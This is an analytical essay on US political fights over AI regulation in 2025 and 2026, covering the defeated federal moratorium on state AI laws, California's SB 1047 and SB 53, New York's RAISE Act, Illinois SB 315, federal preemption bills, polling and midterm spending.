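In the summer of 2025, the left and right both asked Congress to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from Donald Trump's main tax and spending bill, though they have yet to ask it for the same AI rule. House Republicans had added the ban, and few people noticed it until the House had passed the bill. According to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, said she would have voted no if she had known about the ban.

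Senator Ted Cruz then had to fit the ban into the simple-majority budget procedure that Democrats had used for their 2022 climate law. That procedure excludes clauses that have little to do with the budget, so he tied the ban to federal grants for broadband and AI. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reported that this backfired because campaigners warned states that they could lose their share of the whole $42 billion broadband programme, not just their share of $500 million in new money.

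### Who opposed the ban on state laws

Opponents of the proposed ban on state AI regulation included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and organisations from the Heritage Foundation on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, published by the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, led by Maria Cantwell. The campaign group Demand Progress organised more than 140 civil society groups against the ban, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. 260 state legislators, half of them Republicans, also urged Congress to remove it.

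They opposed the ban for different reasons. The Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, supported Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" but wouldn't give up their states' power to protect citizens. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, didn't want to lose a child protection law that her legislature had just passed. On Steve Bannon's show, the conservative activist Mike Davis called the ban an "AI amnesty" for big technology companies, as Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) reported. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights worried about AI systems that deny people health care, faked intimate images and scams aimed at the elderly, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*.

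Hardly anyone mentioned catastrophe. The blog post *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* complains about this and names the podcaster Joe Rogan as the exception. According to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, Greene said she wouldn't vote for "the development of Skynet", the hostile AI in the Terminator films. But she mostly objected to the loss of states' rights.

### Two days in the Senate

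On Sunday 29 June, Cruz reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the ban's loudest Republican critic. The deal would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on the use of artists' voices and likenesses. Blackburn also thought it would help her bill on children's online safety, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*.

That night, LawAI published an analysis suggesting that the exemptions might not work. They would not have covered a state law that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and a company could argue that almost any strict law did. Advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday, while Bannon and Davis reportedly called Blackburn's office. Late that evening she abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in proposing to strike the whole ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to do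 so shortly after 4 a.m. on Tuesday.

The margin is a poor guide to how many senators disliked the ban. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, called the vote "a really close win" for the ban's opponents. He said Republican leaders knew they had lost and wanted a unanimous vote to reunite their party before the final vote on the bill. Even Cruz voted to strike his own clause.

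The arithmetic supports him, since Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats. If all 47 Democrats and independents voted to strike the ban, they needed four Republicans, because a tie would have left it in the bill. Woolf names Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson as Republicans who rebelled, so Blackburn may have been the fourth. One reporter counted three likely Republican opponents that night, though Davis replied that there were more.

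The coalition therefore had to be ideologically diverse to win. Another hundred progressive groups would have added nothing to the 47 votes that opponents already had, while a few trusted conservatives could reach the undecided senators. This strategy, known as identity vouching, had also worked for prison reform, but here it was carried out over a weekend.

The evidence that outsiders changed the result is unusually good. Blackburn switched within about a day of the analysis and the phone calls, citing "problems with the language", which fits LawAI's objection. WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states* reports Cruz saying that his compromise could have "passed easily" but that "outside interests opposed that deal". Although Cruz had a motive to blame someone else, he had no obvious reason to flatter his opponents.

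It is harder to say which outsiders mattered most. In a Verge article that techyes copied, Davis claimed that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times. He also said he had texted Trump to urge him to stay neutral. Both claims come from a campaigner describing his own success. The calls may have prompted Blackburn to read LawAI's analysis, which may in turn have kept her from ignoring them.

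Transformer credited AI safety groups with building the coalition but considered the vote more a defeat for big technology companies than a victory for AI safety. Blackburn had, after all, accepted a ban that she thought would spare child safety laws. Transformer's editor bet that a ban aimed only at laws on extreme risks would have passed. That is plausible, but the vote still helped AI safety a lot. California passed a law on extreme risks less than three months later, and Cruz's ban would have discouraged the state from enforcing it.

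### Later attempts to override the states

That November, Republicans considered adding a similar ban to the annual defence bill. Trump called for "one Federal Standard", and much of the old coalition reassembled. State attorneys general and more than 270 state lawmakers wrote to Congress, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). UnHerd (2025) listed opponents including Bannon, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, and California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) voted by a supermajority to oppose any such ban.

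On 2 December, House majority leader Steve Scalise said the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for a proposal to block state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). In MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) credited a coalition of parents, state lawmakers, faith leaders and workers with getting the proposal dropped from the bill.

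But opponents didn't need as broad a coalition this time. Unlike the budget bill, the defence bill could be filibustered, so it needed 60 Senate votes. Sen. Markey's office had urged Democrats to oppose the entire bill if it included the ban. If at least 41 had agreed, they could have blocked it without any Republican votes. Conservative opposition may have made Scalise's decision easier, but we can't tell whether it changed the outcome.

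Trump then tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. In an executive order on 11 December, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. By mid-June 2026, the White House had given no sign of withholding the money, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

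The pressure may have worked better in Colorado, whose 2024 law regulated AI used for important decisions such as hiring. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in court. In May 2026, before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mostly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Polis already had doubts about the original law when he signed it, so the lawsuits may only have sped up its replacement. The people who had defeated preemption in Congress couldn't make him keep it.

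The administration has kept trying to override state AI laws. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which Congress had not enacted as of late November. In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that laws like Colorado's are invalid where they conflict with federal rules. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

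### How SB 1047 became SB 53

California's two main AI safety bills, both written by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, show what supporters of AI regulation have had to give up to get a law. The legislature passed the first, SB 1047, in 2024 after ten major revisions, by the count of Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024) in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later.

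| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main supporters | AI safety groups, the youth group Encode, the actors' union, Elon Musk, prominent AI researchers | AI safety groups, Encode, Anthropic |
| Main opponents | OpenAI, Google, Meta, venture capitalists, some Democrats in Congress | Business and technology trade associations |
| Models covered | Trained with over 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million | Trained with over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers with over $500 million in revenue |
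| Safety plan | Publish and follow one | Publish and follow one |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Prohibited | No prohibition |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
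| Maximum fine | 10% of the computing cost of training for a first violation that causes serious harm, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 and SB 53 both score six out of six for specificity, since each sets out who must do what, when and with what penalty, but SB 53 is much less strict. For a first serious violation, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $10 million against the developer of a model that cost $100 million to train. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million, which is 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year.

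Newsom's stated reasons for the veto don't explain these cuts very well. He objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model would be used in risky settings. SB 53 has the same computing threshold and puts most of its duties on even fewer companies, so he should have disliked it too if coverage was his main concern.

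Industry pressure probably explains more. Much of the technology industry fought SB 1047 "with all their might", according to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, although the bill would have covered few companies. After the veto, Newsom appointed a panel of experts, who stressed transparency, and Wiener based SB 53 largely on their report. He also won a clear endorsement from Anthropic, which had given only lukewarm support to the final version of SB 1047. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

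Adding conservatives to the coalition didn't cause these losses. Democrats held more than two thirds of the seats in both chambers, so Wiener needed a Democratic governor's signature and less opposition from AI companies. SB 53 counts as dilution by a broader coalition only if Newsom and Anthropic are considered new members. Its supporters still gained something from the compromise, since SB 1047 never became law.

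### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act lost some of the same provisions. The legislature passed it by large majorities in June 2025. That version set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and prohibited companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. They removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. But they kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents and added an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. As in California, a Democratic governor weakened a bill that a Democratic legislature had passed.

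Illinois went further than California or New York. Its bill, SB 315, took much of its content from those states but also required developers to hire an independent auditor. That requirement survived, and Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill in July 2026. The audits will start in 2028.

The auditors will check whether companies follow their own safety policies. A company with an undemanding policy could therefore pass easily, but outsiders would at least learn whether it keeps its promises.

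The Illinois bill passed almost unanimously, so a stricter law can clearly win Republican support. But Democrats controlled the legislature and the governorship, so the vote is not evidence that Republicans made the law stricter or were needed to pass it. The sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, could also point to similar laws already enacted in California and New York, an advantage Wiener didn't have in 2024.

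These laws are evidence on whether a weak law makes a stronger one easier to pass or gives politicians an excuse to stop. California settled for requiring companies to publish plans and report incidents, New York required faster reporting, and Illinois added audits. The requirements have grown stricter, but SB 1047 would have required audits from 2026. It took two years and a different state to recover that one provision, and no state has yet recovered the bill's prohibition on releasing dangerous models.

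### What became of the statements' demands in Washington

None of the open letters and declarations of 2025 and 2026 has led to a binding federal law on frontier AI. By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Committees had approved 11 over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

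| Demand | What followed by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Prohibit superintelligence (October 2025 statement and Pro-Human AI Declaration) | Sanders and Casar proposed a ban, but neither chamber has voted on it |
| Require tests and government approval before deployment (Humans First letter) | Trump ordered voluntary reviews |
| Hold executives criminally responsible for catastrophic harm (Pro-Human AI Declaration) | No federal law |
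| Support international work on ways to pace AI development (*Pacing the Frontier*) | No federal law |

The Humans First letter came closest to getting a quick response. In May 2026, its signatories asked Trump to order mandatory tests. Around the start of June, he signed an order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The timing suggests a link, but nobody has published evidence that the letter prompted the order, which may already have been in preparation. Even if the letter helped bring about the reviews, it did not get the signatories the mandatory tests they had asked for.

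Both supporters and opponents of AI regulation can quote Trump's later remarks. After calling fears of AI catastrophe a hoax in September, he announced an AI task force in October and said in early November that he didn't mind guardrails, as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China. Two weeks later, Bloomberg quoted him as telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Campaigners can treat his remark about guardrails as progress, but it places no requirements on companies.

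The most serious attempt at a federal law began in June, when Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft with two more Democrats and two more Republicans. Roll Call reported that the draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. These developers would also have faced audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). On penalties and audits, this bipartisan draft was stricter than SB 53, which Democrats wrote and passed.

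In exchange, the draft would have preempted state law by replacing the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules and stopping states from making new rules on AI development for three years. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called this a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who also signed the Humans First letter, praised the draft for being bipartisan and addressing loss of control but rejected the preemption clause. House Democrats came out against the draft within hours.

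In July, the sponsors introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as drawn from the larger draft. It would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Child protection laws and rules for businesses that merely use AI would stay in force. In November, Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", which would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one.

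For example, if the federal law required incident reports within 72 hours, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline and another state could require reports within 24 hours. The federal deadline would override California's usual 15-day limit. Someone would still have to decide which law is more protective when a state's deadlines are shorter than the federal ones but its fines are lower.

So this bill became more acceptable to opponents of preemption, whereas the state bills lost provisions. Trahan called for the change about two weeks after Democrats won the House, which suggests that the election gave her more bargaining power. But the June criticism could have had the same effect. Congress has passed neither version.

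Broad support has already produced a binding federal AI law on a narrower subject. In 2025, Congress passed the Take It Down Act with wide bipartisan support and an endorsement from Melania Trump. It bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI fakes, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The law addressed a harm that was easy to recognise and that few companies wanted to defend, advantages that a law on catastrophic risk lacks.

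### What the polls can explain

In a spring 2025 Gallup survey of more than 3,000 American adults, 80% chose an option saying the government should keep rules on AI safety and data security in place, "even if it means developing AI capabilities at a slower rate". Support was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents, according to Matsui (2025), in *Matsui letter opposing AI moratorium and proposed AI preemption executive order*.

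The Future of Life Institute got a similar figure when it tested its own declaration on 1,004 likely voters in February 2026. In its *New Poll* (2026), 80% preferred a future in which humans stay in charge, children are protected and companies answer for harm, while 10% preferred one in which AI moves fast, heavy rules are avoided and markets decide what works. Among Trump voters, the split was 73% to 14%.

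Those choices were not evenly matched. A voter who wants to protect children but fears falling behind China would probably pick the first option, and might still oppose a particular law. The institute also asked people whether they agreed that superintelligence should be prohibited until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and controllably. Of those asked, 69% agreed, 9% disagreed, and more than a fifth did neither.

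Sampling error is a smaller problem than question wording. The reported margin of error is 4.7 percentage points, which matches a simple random sample of about 435 people, since (0.98 / 0.047)² ≈ 435. If about half of that effective sample voted for Trump, the margin for Trump voters is about 6.7 points. An error of that size can't turn 73% support into a minority, but asking about a specific bill with specific costs might.

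Public opinion also can't explain much of the difference between the cases, though popular support may be necessary for a law to pass. Regulation was popular both when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and when he signed SB 53. It was popular while House committees approved bills and while the House declined to vote on them.

Incidents help explain which arguments worked. Parents whose children had died after being harmed online asked senators to remove the ban on state laws. In September 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine testified to Congress about their 16-year-old son, who had killed himself after conversations with ChatGPT. Such cases make child safety hard to oppose, but politicians can respond by passing a law on chatbots that does not regulate the most dangerous models.

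### Money and the 2026 midterms

In August 2025, AI companies and investors pledged $200 million to two political funds that would oppose politicians sceptical of AI. By the midterms, however, groups that wanted stricter rules had outspent them. Gage counts $44.4 million spent by AI safety and populist funds and $27.9 million by the industry's side.

Leading the Future, the main fund for lighter regulation, lost all three competitive general election races it entered. The Anthropic-backed Public First network supported candidates from both parties. Among those Gage names, all four Democrats won, but Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska was the only one of five Republicans to win. One of the winning Democrats was Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and will now take up AI regulation in Congress.

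Gage also reports that the left-wing populists' two funds won "11 for 11" against the candidates they targeted. Both funds targeted Jon Husted, so they defeated ten different people, nine of them Republicans. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that year. Someone who knew nothing about AI could have predicted almost all of these results, as well as the three races that Leading the Future lost, by assuming that Republicans in close races would lose.

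The elections are therefore weak evidence about whether AI money or AI policy wins seats. AI was rarely the main campaign issue, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). To isolate the effect of AI spending, researchers would need to compare similar races with and without it, which is difficult when the funds choose races they expect to be close or winnable.

Local ballots provide clearer evidence because people voted directly on data centres. Voters opposed them in 40 of 41 measures across ten states. Farmers, environmentalists and people worried about their bills could all vote to restrict construction without agreeing on what else to do about AI. But the measures were about data centres, so the results don't show how the same people would vote on model testing.

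### Is the blocking record better?

In Congress, opponents of federal preemption of state AI laws stopped it twice in 2025, while supporters of binding rules for frontier AI have not won a floor vote. Those supporters have done better in the states, with laws in California, New York and Illinois, but Democrats controlled all three and could pass the laws without conservative help.

The evidence that coalitions caused these outcomes varies a lot.

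| Outcome | Strongest rival explanation | Evidence that the coalition mattered | Evidence that its ideological breadth mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate strikes the ban on state laws, July 2025 | The threat to broadband money turned states against it | Strong | Strong |
| Republicans leave the ban out of the defence bill, December 2025 | Democrats could have blocked it alone | Moderate | Weak |
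| California enacts SB 53, September 2025 | The new text asked much less of companies | Moderate | Weak |
| New York enacts the RAISE Act, December 2025 | Hochul got the changes she wanted | Moderate | Weak |
| Illinois enacts SB 315, July 2026 | Democrats controlled the state and could copy other laws | Moderate | Weak |
| Trump orders voluntary reviews, June 2026 | Officials had their own worries about cyberattacks | Weak | Weak |

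Part of the difference comes from the way Congress works. Suppose a bill has a 50% chance at each of three steps: passing the House, passing the Senate and getting the president's signature. It becomes law one time in eight, so its opponents win seven times in eight. They would defeat two such bills in a row 77% of the time, even if they were no better organised than anyone else.

The ban that the Senate rejected in July was harder to defeat than a typical bill. It had already passed the House, had the support of Republican leaders and the White House, and needed only a simple majority in the Senate. The opponents' different reasons for opposing it also helped them. Cruz could satisfy Blackburn on child safety, but he would then have had to satisfy the governors on states' rights and Bannon on big technology companies.

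This variety works against the same coalition when it tries to pass a law, because any member may prefer no law to a disappointing one. Steinhauser liked much of the Obernolte-Trahan draft but opposed it because of preemption. Opponents of strict rules also benefit from the number of steps a bill must pass. AI companies lost in July 2025, when they needed Congress to act, but have done well when inaction was enough.

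From January, Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress and can reject preemption without Republican votes. To pass strict rules, they will still need some Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.
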